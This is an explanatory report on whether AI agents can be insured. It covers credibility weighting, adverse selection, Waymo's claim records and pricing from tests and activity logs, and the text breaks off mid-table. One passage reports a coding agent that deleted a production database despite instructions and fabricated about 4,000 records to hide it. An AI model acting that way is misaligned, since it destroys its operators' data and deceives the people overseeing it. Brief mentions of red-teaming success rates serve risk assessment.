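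Whether a risk is insurable also depends on the cost of the insurer's capital. In a simulated portfolio, Xu and colleagues compared each agent run's value to the buyer with its full cost, including the expected claim, administration and a charge for very large losses. Every run was worth insuring when that charge was zero, but only 51.5% were at the highest charge tested. Adding the best available control, such as a review before a risky step, raised that share to 67.5%. Human review can therefore make a run insurable that would otherwise be too expensive to cover, which complicates the idea that insurance will replace human review.

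In a Geneva Association survey from early 2025, more than two-thirds of the 600 firms said they would pay premiums at least 10% higher for cover of generative AI. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said so. The Geneva Association calls the overall figure surprisingly high and advises caution. Firms could also say yes without committing to buy anything.

### Taking care after the policy starts

An insurer sets its premium based on the care it expects the customer to take, and loses money if the customer takes less. Suppose the retailer could pay an employee $3,000 a year to check the refund agent's logs each morning, which would cut the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. Without insurance, the check would reduce the retailer's expected losses by $5,000 a year. With the policy, the retailer bears only the first $50,000 of a loss, so the check saves it $500 a year, less than the $3,000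 it costs. The insurer saves the other $4,500, so it has good reason to require the check if it can find out whether anyone is doing it.

The retailer might also give the agent riskier work once the retailer is insured. Xu and colleagues warn of this, and add that the companies providing agents may invest less in safety if insurance pays for failures. The Geneva Association report suggests that insurers could require audits, reporting and restrictions on use. These requirements help with carelessness only if the insurer checks during the policy that they are being met, since the retailer can change its agent at any time.

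Insurers normally refuse to pay for losses that the policyholder causes on purpose. When an AI agent causes the loss, it is less clear whose intent counts. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to change anything, then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. They ask whether such deception would trigger an exclusion, and say that traditional policies don't adequately address the question. Asking what the policyholder intended would make more sense. The loss would then count as accidental if the agent disobeyed the company, but not if the company had told it to mislead customers.

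### Who buys the cover?

Information asymmetry affects who buys insurance, as well as what customers do after they buy it (moral hazard). If an insurer cannot tell safer customers from riskier ones, it has to charge them similar prices. The safer customers find the price too high and leave, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Xu and colleagues simulated this in a market for agent insurance. They gave four types of work equal market shares and assumed a failure rate and a cost per failure for each. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per run, which averages about $19,900 across the four types. An insurer charging a single flat price would need to collect that much per run before expenses.

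| Type of work | Assumed chance of failure per run | Average loss after a failure | Expected loss per run | At a flat price of $19,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,200 | Underpays by about $55,000 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 | Overpays by about $17,000 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 | Overpays by about $19,000 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $300 | Overpays by about $20,000 |

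If the document and support customers leave, the average expected loss of the remaining two groups is about $39,000. The coding customers then have even more reason to leave, and the price rises towards the $75,200 needed to cover financial work alone. The simulation shows the same pattern, with the flat price rising as low-risk customers leave and financial customers make up more of the pool.

The dollar figures are not a forecast, because no company would keep using a financial agent that failed in 15% of its runs if each failure cost half a million dollars. The simulated insurer also has less information than a real one, which could ask whether an agent makes payments or summarises documents and set its premium accordingly.

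Customers who do the same kind of work are harder to separate. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that give customers financial advice. They may look alike to an insurer even though only one has robust filters and human oversight. Models of similar ability can also differ greatly in their safeguards. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models, the results varied widely.

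Some evidence suggests that riskier companies are keener to buy insurance. In the Geneva Association survey, demand was higher among firms that used generative AI more often or had suffered severe failures. That fits adverse selection, though a firm may also want insurance because a bad experience has made it more careful. Insurers are poorly placed to tell which explanation applies, since a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey, quoted by CSIS, found that they do not always know whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business. An insurer that doesn't know this could hardly know whether the retailer's clerks still approve refunds. It might charge the same premium to a retailer that had kept its clerks and one that had dismissed them, and the policy would be a better deal for the second.

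### How two assessments scored AI

The Geneva Association report rates generative AI green, yellow or red on each of Berliner's nine criteria for insurability, where red means that the criterion is violated under traditional insurance models. CSIS counts three reds, five yellows and one green, but one passage of its paper lists loss frequency among the reds and another lists average loss instead. Average loss is correct, because the Geneva Association's summary singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The full report is fairly optimistic about loss frequency and predicts enough losses in the medium term to base estimates on.

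These marks are expert opinion, based on insurance theory and practical experience. The Geneva Association report calls them "inherently subjective" and says others might mark a criterion yellow instead of red. The survey of 600 firms measured how companies use generative AI and what insurance they want, and could not show how often the technology causes losses. The report also assesses all of generative AI together, including deepfakes and misinformation. It describes older AI systems as relatively insurable because they do narrow tasks within defined limits. A refund agent with one task and a spending cap has some of the same advantages, even though it runs on a general-purpose model.

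*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* instead scores individual perils against the six tests. Some of its results follow. Hallucination means generating false content, and model drift means gradually losing accuracy as the world diverges from the model's training data.

| Peril | Chance | Measurable | Independent | Bounded | Affordable | Not deliberate or careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
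| Hallucination | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model drift | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bias | Pass | Partly | Partly | Pass | Partly | Pass |
| Lethal trifecta | Partly | Partly | Pass | Pass | Partly | Partly |
| Staff use of unapproved AI | Partly | Partly | Pass | Partly | Partly | Fail |
| Dependence on a shared foundation model | Pass | Partly | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

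Dependence on a shared model fails the affordability test because a premium large enough to cover everyone's losses at once would be more than any customer would pay. It passes the test that losses not be deliberate or careless, because the retailer doesn't control the model provider.

The passes for hallucination are less reassuring than they look. The paper counts the maximum loss as bounded because contracts and policy limits cap what the insurer pays, but they don't cap the harm to customers. It counts the premium as feasible because several insurers already quote one. That is reasonable evidence that the risk is insurable, but anyone who then treats insurability as evidence of safety is relying on the insurers' willingness to sell. The independence score also depends on what causes the hallucinations. If an update to a shared model makes thousands of agents hallucinate in the same way,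 those losses belong in the bottom row of the table.

A companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents classified none as model drift, so the public record can't confirm that the probability of drift is measurable. Munich Re has insured drift since 2018 and may know more, but it doesn't publish its losses for the product. The six-test scores come from the paper's own reasoning, not from its three independent coders, who classified what insurers publicly say they cover.

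The two assessments disagree less than their headline results suggest. A single retailer's refund agent could plausibly pass most of the tests if it had a narrow task, firm caps and good logs. Its insurer would still have trouble seeing how the retailer runs it, and if many insured agents shared a model, their policies could all produce claims at once, adding up to one large loss.

### Uninsurable and unsafe are different

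Nuclear power shows that an activity can be uninsurable without being especially dangerous. American plants have become much safer, but private insurers still limit how much cover they offer because a single accident could exhaust their capital.

Cars, by contrast, kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, yet insurers compete to cover them. Most crashes are separate accidents with modest costs, and there are so many drivers that an insurer can predict its yearly claims well. Cars were insurable even when driving was far more dangerous than it is now. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, as CSIS notes. Trout and colleagues report that deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, helped by safety research that insurers paid for.

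## How long a record does an insurer need before it can trust an agent?

A car insurer can quote for a new driver because it has records of millions of similar drivers. For the retailer's refund agent, an insurer has at best a short record of that agent and a somewhat longer record of similar agents. Actuaries combine two such records using credibility theory, which determines how much weight to give the agent's own results relative to the average for similar agents. A year or two without claims often lowers the insurer's estimate of future claims only slightly.

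### Weighing the agent's own record

The insurer's estimate of how often an agent will produce a claim is a weighted average:

estimate = *Z* × (the agent's own claim rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the comparison group's claim rate).

The weight *Z*, called the credibility of the agent's record, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the insurer uses only the group's rate, and at 1 it uses only the agent's record. The agent's and the group's records can both be measured in deployment-years. A deployment-year is one agent working for one customer for one year, so 50 retailers using the same refund agent for a year produce 50 deployment-years.

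The classical way to choose *Z* starts from the number of claims that would let an insurer rely on the agent's record alone. By convention, the insurer wants a 90% chance that the observed number of claims is within 5% of its long-run average. If claims are independent and arrive at a steady rate, a record that averages *n* claims has a standard deviation of √*n*, and about 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The insurer therefore needs 1.645 × √*n* to be no more than 0.05 × *n*, which gives

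*n* = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

With fewer than 1,082 claims, the weight *Z* is √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is the number of claims, so a record of about 271 claims gets half weight. This standard covers only how often claims happen. If their sizes also vary widely, as they do for AI agents, the insurer needs more claims.

Few agents could meet this standard. If refund agents produce 0.02 claims per deployment-year, as in the earlier example, they would take about 54,000 deployment-years to produce 1,082 claims. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would have to wait about 54 years.

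The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published a different formula in 1967. It gives an agent's record more weight when the comparison group is a poor guide to any one member:

*Z* = *n* / (*n* + *K*), where *K* = E[σ²(*θ*)] / Var[μ(*θ*)].

Here *n* is the agent's experience in deployment-years, and *θ* stands for whatever makes one agent riskier than another. The numerator is the variance in an agent's yearly claims due to luck, averaged over the group. The denominator is the variance of the agents' true claim rates. *K* is large when luck causes much more of the variation in claims than real differences between agents do.

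Suppose that the comparison group has 0.02 claims per deployment-year and *K* is 100. One vendor's refund agent has worked for 50 deployment-years without a claim. *Z* is 50/150, or one third, and the estimate is

(1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 0.02) = 0.0133.

The clean record has lowered the estimated risk by only a third. Under the pricing formula used earlier for the retailer, the premium would fall from $12,600 to $8,400.

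*K* is the number of deployment-years of average experience that the insurer adds to the agent's own record. Here it adds 100 deployment-years with two claims. With the agent's 50 claim-free deployment-years, that makes two claims in 150, which is 0.0133 again. This caution is reasonable because an agent with an average claim rate would go 50 deployment-years without a claim 37% of the time, and an agent twice as risky would do so about one time in seven. Some of those years may also produce claims later, since people can sue long after the mistake that harmed them.

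The classical rule is much stricter. At the group's rate, 50 deployment-years should produce one claim, so *Z* is √(1/1,082), or 0.03, and the estimate falls only to 0.0194. Bühlmann's formula makes better use of the evidence, but the insurer has to know *K*. A value of 100 implies that agents' true claim rates have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so some agents are several times as risky as others. If the standard deviation were only 0.005, *K* would be 800, and the same clean record would get a weight of only 6%. Measuring that spread requires records from many agents, so an insurer new to the market has to guess *K*.

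### When the agent changes

Both formulas assume that the agent insured this year is the same one that produced the record. A vendor that switches to a new foundation model changes much of what made the agent safe or dangerous. One simple way to allow for this is to halve the weight of all older experience with each new version. If each version adds 50 deployment-years and none produces a claim, the weighted record grows as follows.

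| Version in use | Deployment-years so far | Effective deployment-years | *Z* | Estimated claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.0133 |
| Second | 100 | 75 | 0.43 | 0.0114 |
| Third | 150 | 87.5 | 0.47 | 0.0107 |
| Fourth | 200 | 93.8 | 0.48 | 0.0103 |
| Tenth | 500 | 99.9 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |

The effective experience is 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, which never exceeds 100. *Z* therefore stays below one half, and the estimate stays above half the group's rate, however long the agent goes without a claim. If old experience kept its full weight, ten versions without a claim would raise *Z* to 0.83 and lower the estimate to 0.0033.

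The halving is only an illustration. A small correction to the agent's instructions might leave nearly all of its record relevant, while a new foundation model might leave very little. An insurer can't safely assume that an old clean record understates how reliable the updated agent will be, even if newer models are usually better. Trout and colleagues say that models' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and a retailer is likely to give a more capable agent riskier work.

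They also note that the length of task coding agents can finish without human help has been doubling roughly every four months. They conclude that models based on past claims will keep lagging behind the agents they describe, and that an insurer's private claims data will quickly lose its value. But they also estimate that developing an AI agent, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with ten years for a car, so vendors may be able to correct a fault much sooner than a carmaker could.

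Rapid growth can also add data faster than old data is lost. The limit of 100 applies only because each version adds the same amount of experience. Suppose a refund agent works for 1,000 retailers and its vendor releases three versions a year. Each version adds 333 deployment-years, and by the end of the first year the effective total is 583, which gives a *Z* of 0.85. On these assumptions, the number of comparable deployments matters far more than the number of years.

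The calculation treats the 1,000 deployments as independent, but they all run on the same model. If that model has a fault that only an unusual message would trigger, all 1,000 could have clean records until somebody sends the message. For that fault, the insurer's evidence is closer to one observation than to 1,000.

### Choosing a comparison group

With a *Z* of one third, two thirds of the estimate comes from the comparison group, so the choice of group can matter more than the agent's own record. If the right group for the vendor's agent had 0.06 claims per deployment-year instead of 0.02, and *K* stayed at 100, the estimate after 50 deployment-years without a claim would be 0.04, double the 0.02 the insurer would have started with if it had chosen the safer group.

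Human clerks are an obvious comparison, since the agent does their job. But a clerk who misreads the returns policy handles perhaps a few hundred cases a day, and colleagues may notice. Clerks also don't usually start behaving like a different person after a serious mistake, whereas Trout and colleagues report that AI agents have taken on new personas after making one. A clerk's good performance last month is fairly good evidence about next month, but an agent's may be weaker.

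Ordinary business software is also a misleading comparison group, because it usually does one bounded job and gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A conventional refund program that handles a case correctly once will keep doing so until somebody changes it. The refund agent might read two similar complaints differently, and customers can write anything they like to it. An insurer that judged the agent by software vendors' records would be relying on products that don't have this weakness.

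Human cases are more useful for estimating how much a failure costs. Trout and colleagues argue that a company's legal exposure is much the same whether a chatbot or an employee reproduces copyrighted text, causes a data breach, gives bad financial advice or defames someone. An insurer could use human cases to estimate the cost of one wrongful refund or one leaked file, but would still need to know how many times an agent might repeat the mistake before anyone stopped it.

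The best comparison group is other AI agents in the same defined role. Few insurers have records on many such agents, and some of those records come from older models, so the group's average also goes out of date. Sharing records would let insurers give them more weight. If five insurers each had 50 deployment-years of experience with one vendor's agent, each would give its own record a weight of 0.33. Pooling the records would raise the weight to 0.71. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents for this reason, but they expect insurers to resist, because an insurer earns more from a new risk when no other insurer can price it.

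Medical insurers have overcome that reluctance before. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, they worked with the American Society of Anesthesiologists to pool confidential claims, study the causes and publish better practices. Doctors who adopted the practices got premiums 15–25% lower. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major reason for the drop, though monitoring equipment and training were also changing. The claims helped by showing what went wrong, which requires far fewer than 1,082 claims.

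### How many tasks without a failure?

A customer may reply that its agent has completed thousands of tasks without a failure. The rule of three is a quick way to judge such a record. If *n* independent and comparable tasks produce no failures, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. An agent with failure rate *p* completes *n* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

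To support a claim that an agent fails no more than once in a million tasks, a vendor needs about three million comparable tasks without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. An agent that handles 500 refunds a day for one retailer would take more than 16 years to reach three million. If the vendor's agent handled that many for each of 1,000 retailers, it would take six days.

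Those six days would probably be a poor sample because they might not include the Christmas rush, a change in the returns policy or a fraudster with a new trick. A million routine refunds provide little evidence about how the agent would handle any of these. The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Complaints can reveal refunds that were wrongly refused, but a customer who receives money by mistake has good reason not to report it.

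The more a failure costs, the stronger the evidence should be. If the agent sends a $200 refund to the wrong person once in 1,000 cases, the average cost is 20 cents per refund, and 3,000 refunds without an error are enough to rule out a much higher error rate. For the $500,000 failure in the earlier example, the vendor would need 150 deployment-years without one, or about 27 million refunds, to show with 95% confidence that it happens in no more than 2% of deployment-years.

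The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 6% a year for the 50 claim-free deployment-years. This is consistent with the credibility estimate of 1.33%, which is the insurer's best estimate of the rate, because 6% is only the highest rate that the record alone can't rule out. If the insurer also uses the comparison group, and assumes as usual in this kind of calculation that agents' true claim rates follow a gamma distribution, it can be 95% confident that this agent's rate is below about 3.2%.

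An insurer can tolerate that uncertainty more easily than a certifier can, because it pools the risks of many agents and could make a profit while knowing little about any one of them. A certifier has to judge whether a particular agent can work without a clerk, and pooling doesn't help with that.

### Is AI in general becoming less risky?

If AI systems are failing less often with each use, a comparison group of older agents would overstate the risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tried to measure this with an index, published by Trout and colleagues in July 2026, that divides a measure of AI incidents by a measure of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 350% a year, so the ratio fell by about 80% over the period.

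The incident measure combines reports in a public database, lawsuits over generative AI, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about misuse of their services. The measure of use combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which is given double weight. To see whether any one source drove the result, the company recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. With one series removed, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

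These checks show that the fall doesn't depend on a particular data series, but not that the series measure the right thing. A harmful event, a blocked attempt at misuse and an unproven allegation in a lawsuit all count as incidents. Most of the usage figures concern consumers talking to chatbots, whereas an insurer would want to know about companies running agents. The index has only three yearly values, and some of the data for 2023 are missing. Companies also have reasons to keep failures quiet, and journalists may lose interest in minor ones as AI becomes familiar. Either could make the ratio fall even if safety didn't improve.

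The size of the fall also depends heavily on which measures are compared. Public incidents per dollar of business spending on models fell by 91%, largely because spending rose 25-fold. OpenAI's moderation figures relative to daily ChatGPT messages, the only comparison within a single company, fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI may have been catching a larger share of misuse by 2025, which would hide some improvement. Trout and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and call the result "directional but not definitive".

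The index doesn't measure the cost of incidents, which an insurer needs to know to set a price. If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss rose fivefold, the expected loss per use would be unchanged. Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing as companies give AI more consequential work. The index suggests that an old claim rate is too high for routine failures, but an insurer can't use it to work out the new rate, for refund agents or anything else.

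A deployment-year is a crude measure of experience. The company's partners report that a customer's use of AI often jumps when the customer moves from a trial to everyday operation. Fifty clean deployment-years of small trials might contain less experience than one busy year at a large retailer, so an insurer would do better to count refunds than deployment-years.

### The record of driverless cars

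Driverless cars come closest to having the record that AI agents need. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, adjusted for the postal areas where the taxis drove. Claims are a convenient benchmark because insurers record them for both kinds of driver, whereas people fail to report many crashes to the police.

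The first comparison covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims and significantly fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the injury claim rate was about 0.8 per million miles. Human drivers had roughly one per million, judging by the figures in the later study, so the record was only just long enough to show that Waymo had a lower rate.

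The later study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities, over which Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports these as reductions of 88% and 92% compared with human drivers in the same areas. A fairer comparison might be with people in newer cars, which have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86% and 90% compared with cars from 2018–2021.

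Eleven claims are about 1% of the classical standard, which would give Waymo's own claim rate a weight of just 0.10. Yet the study is good evidence that the taxis cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance, and the taxis had two. Two claims are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, and even seven would be a reduction of about 70%. But that is a thirtyfold range, so the record is still far too short to set an accurate premium.

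Waymo has since driven more than ten times as far, with 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its public data, which count crashes instead of claims, show 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but it must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and outside researchers can download the underlying data.

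An independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*, found a smaller advantage. The three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They read descriptions of individual crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

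The studies count different events, so their percentages don't have to match. An insurer that paid mostly for dented bumpers would care more about the 68% than the 95%. In all of the studies, Waymo's taxis were much safer overall than human drivers.

#### Pricing one city at a time

An insurer also has to price each city, and the record for a single city is much smaller. Jang applied Bühlmann's approach to 648 crashes in about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The rates below are in crashes per million miles, and the blended rate combines a city's own rate with the overall rate of 5.59.

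| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | *Z* | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, the distance a city would need before its own record counted for half. The weights are low partly because Jang measured how much crash rates varied between periods and software versions, instead of assuming only chance variation. Some of that variation may come from errors in the mileage, which Jang had to estimate from Waymo's announcements. In Jang's more detailed model, the busiest combinations of city and software version get almost full weight. The low weights in the table are therefore less certain than the general point that splitting a large record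 leaves little data in each part.

Jang also estimated crash rates for cities where the taxis had no record, giving the most weight to data from similar existing cities. Boston is similar to San Francisco, but its 95% interval still ran from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimate for Boston was 1.18, and a hypothetical first million miles would lower it to 0.55 with no crashes or raise it to 2.19 with three. These middle estimates look too low, since the existing cities averaged 5.59 and the formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. The width of the interval is more informative, and an insurer would face much the same problem with a new retailer that has its own returns policy.

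Borrowing data from similar cities also didn't predict crashes better than treating all the cities alike. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage reliably. Similarly, an insurer that sorted retailers by similarity couldn't reliably tell whether this improved its predictions until it had records from enough of them.

Jang calls each software release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk", so driverless cars have the same problem with new versions as AI agents do. The public reports can't show how serious the problem is, because they distinguish only three versions and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crashes.

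#### What insurers made of it

In mid-2026, insurers' trade bodies still wanted more data. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that one American trade body, NAMIC, said insurers needed credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they could charge differently for automated miles. Another, APCIA (2026), said that insurers must be able to identify which driving system and software a vehicle carries. Both groups want carmakers to share data, so they have a reason to stress how much is missing, but their requests match the gaps in Jang's analysis.

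Herger (2026) reported in September that Waymo had partnered with Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, for its European robotaxi fleets. Without knowing the price and terms, we have only weak evidence of how safe Allianz thinks the taxis are. But the deal does show that a large insurer may do business with an operator before the industry agrees on how to price the risk.

#### What agents would need

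Waymo's record is persuasive because it has a clear unit of exposure, the mile. One mile in Phoenix is similar enough to another that researchers can count them and compare rates. Public mileage is unusual even among driverless cars, since operators must report crashes but not miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it cannot show how often their cars crash because it lacks their mileage. AI agents have no standard unit that works across tasks. The retailer could use refunds as its unit if it published how many its agent handled as well as how many went wrong.

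Crashes are also hard to hide. Federal rules require operators to report them, and another driver whose car is damaged has a strong reason to make a claim. Trout and colleagues are still asking governments to make reporting mandatory for severe incidents involving AI agents. Many of the refund agent's errors would give only the retailer a reason to complain, and the retailer might not know about them.

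The human benchmark for driving is unusually good as well. Police and insurers have decades of records from the same streets, including records covering 222 billion miles of human driving in the insurance institute's study. Few retailers know how often their clerks approve refunds they should have refused. They could find out by checking a random sample of old cases before the clerks leave, which would give them a benchmark from their own business to compare an agent against.

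Waymo also operates its own cars, in areas it chooses, with software it controls. The refund agent's behaviour can be changed by the model provider, the vendor that builds the agent or the retailer that writes its instructions. A vendor could get closer to Waymo's position by selling one locked configuration to many retailers, though this would make a shared fault more damaging.

Finally, Waymo could only build a driverless record after its cars began driving without a human. Teoh and colleagues judged 89 of Waymo's crashes serious enough to report to the police, but calculated its driverless crash rate from only the 64 that happened with nobody supervising. Waymo had decided its software was ready through its own safety assessment before each release, and it uses the crash data to check that judgment afterwards. The retailer would also have to decide whether its agent is ready before it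 has an unsupervised record. While a clerk approves every refund, a lack of claims may only mean that the clerk is catching the agent's mistakes, so the insurer can't simply apply the supervised record to unsupervised operation. The refunds the clerk rejects are better evidence of how the agent would do alone.

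## Can tests and activity logs replace a history of claims?

An insurer without past claims can test the agent on simulated work or read logs of what it has done. Both can provide evidence before anyone loses money, and they produce data much faster than claims do. A vendor could run 3,000 simulated refunds overnight, while an agent with a 2% yearly chance of a serious failure would have one about every 50 years on average. It is hard to estimate the expected loss in dollars from a failed test or a risky-looking log.

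### Pricing from tests

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is how often one happens per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The other factors adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

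For example, suppose the refund agent's serious failure happens when the retailer changes its returns policy and the agent misreads the new version. Testers write 1,000 realistic policy changes, and the agent misreads ten of them, or 1%. If the retailer's controls would miss half of these mistakes until they had cost $500,000, each policy change has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious failure. With four changes a year, the yearly chance is 2%. The insurer could then calculate an expected cost of $9,000 a year, as in the earlier example, without having seen any claims.

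Suppose the insurer then gives a 20% discount for good safeguards, makes no adjustment for the retail sector, adds 25% for accumulation risk and wants a 10% profit margin. The premium is $9,000 × 0.8 × 1 × 1.25 / 0.9, or $10,000. The insurer sets these adjustments mostly by judgment. For example, if the safeguards had already lowered the failure rate in the tests, the discount would count them twice.

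Chance is a fairly small source of error in the tests. Ten misreadings in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, and testers could narrow the range by writing more cases. But more cases wouldn't show whether the invented policies resemble the ones the retailer will write, or whether its controls would catch half the mistakes.

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, but they reveal little about a particular deployment. Performance evaluations simulate the agent's job, such as the policy changes above, and measure the failure rate. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out how much damage a hostile customer could do. Chaos testing introduces faults into a system of several agents, such as fabricated data from one of them, to see whether the rest of the system keeps the problem from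 spreading.

Red teaming alone can't put an upper bound on how large a loss could be, because a better attacker may succeed where the testers failed. A payment system that blocks refunds above $5,000 a day provides a firmer bound. Red teaming is more useful for comparing models. Gray Swan, a security company, lists a November 2026 contest in its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attackers got past the safeguards of the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts, compared with 11.4% for the least resistant.

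Unlike old claims, tests show how the agent behaves now, with its current instructions and tools. Test results also go out of date, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat the tests regularly. Some existing standards require testing every quarter.

The pricing factor for system features would depend, for example, on whether the agent acts or only recommends, whether customers can write to it, and how often human reviewers override it. Insurers already price other risks this way. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. American property insurers use a schedule that scores a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, based on its fire department, water supply and emergency communications.

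The fire schedule descends from one published in 1915, so insurers have been able to check it against a century of fires. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents. An insurer can use test results to set its first price, then revise it by credibility weighting as claims arrive. But to know whether a good result justifies a discount of 5%, 40% or nothing, it has to compare the claims of agents that did well on the tests with those of agents that did badly.

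In *The New Frontier*, Schneider and Szpruch make a related proposal in which premiums would rise with each decision the AI system makes, and companies with better testing and monitoring would pay less. A policy could also pay out whenever the system's accuracy fell below an agreed threshold. Insurers already sell something like this for narrower AI models. Dennis Bertram, an underwriter at the insurer Mosaic, gave The Royal Gazette the example of a property valuation model guaranteed to come within 10% of the final sale price. That guarantee is easy to check because every sale provides the actual price. Issuing a refund doesn't show whether the decision was correct, so the retailer would have to pay somebody to recheck a sample.

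Competition may also discourage insurers from asking for good evidence. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) describes a panel at which Szpruch said that cyber insurers had come to rely on superficial surveys, because thorough assessment was difficult and customers often chose the insurer that examined them least closely. Armilla, which sells AI liability cover and was also on the panel, says it bases its decisions on technical evaluations and has turned down customers whose controls were too immature.

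### Pricing one run at a time

Xu and colleagues base the price of insurance on logs. They insure a single run of the agent, defined by the customer, the task and the log of everything the agent did. A price based only on the model would be wrong for most customers, because losses also depend on where the agent is used.

In the worked example, a customer asks a coding agent to fix how a program reads dates and then run a migration (a bulk rewrite of records) on a live database. The agent takes ten actions: six searches and reads, one edit, one test, the migration and a final check. The method scores each action on five dimensions. The migration's scores are as follows.

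| Dimension | What it measures | Score | Weight for coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 | Multiplies the rest |
| Blast radius | How many files, records or people it affects | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent is about the action | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Timing | Where the action comes in the run | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Attribution | How clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss | 0.90 | 0.25 |

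The action's risk score is

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62.

The edit scores 0.08, and the other eight actions score zero because they change nothing. The run's score is 60% of the average action's score plus 40% of the score of the worst actions, so one dangerous action still counts among many harmless ones. This comes to 0.29, which an S-shaped curve converts into a 22% chance of failure.

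The worked example leaves out the deductible, the limit and the discount for losses that would be hard to prove. It puts the insurer's expected cost at $6,453, or 22% of the $29,200 at stake. Charges for very large losses and administration bring the premium to $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake. Few companies would pay that when an engineer could check the migration first.

Two details of the method are doubtful. The example treats the migration alone as "the worst actions", but elsewhere the paper defines them as the worst fifth, which would be two of the ten actions here. Averaging those two lowers the estimated chance of failure to about 13%, so the alarm that stops the agent in the example would not go off, because it requires more than 15%. The method also counts attribution twice. A clearer log raises both the estimated chance of failure and the share of the loss that the customer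 could prove, but good records don't make an agent more likely to fail.

### When is a human check worth its cost?

Xu and colleagues' rule is that a person should review an action only when

expected claim without review − expected claim with review ≥ added cost of review.

They put the cost of an engineer's review at $80. Even if reviews prevented only one in 50 of the failures expected from the migration, each review would avoid an average of $129 in losses, which is more than it costs.

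The rule gives odder results for the refund agent. Suppose the retailer removes the daily cap and lets the agent propose bulk refunds after product recalls. Each proposed payment has a 3% chance of being entirely wrong, and a clerk who reviewed the payments would catch 90% of the errors. The policy still has a $50,000 deductible.

| Proposed payment | Insurer pays if it is wrong | Expected claim avoided | Expected total loss avoided | Cost of check |
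|---|---|---|---|---|
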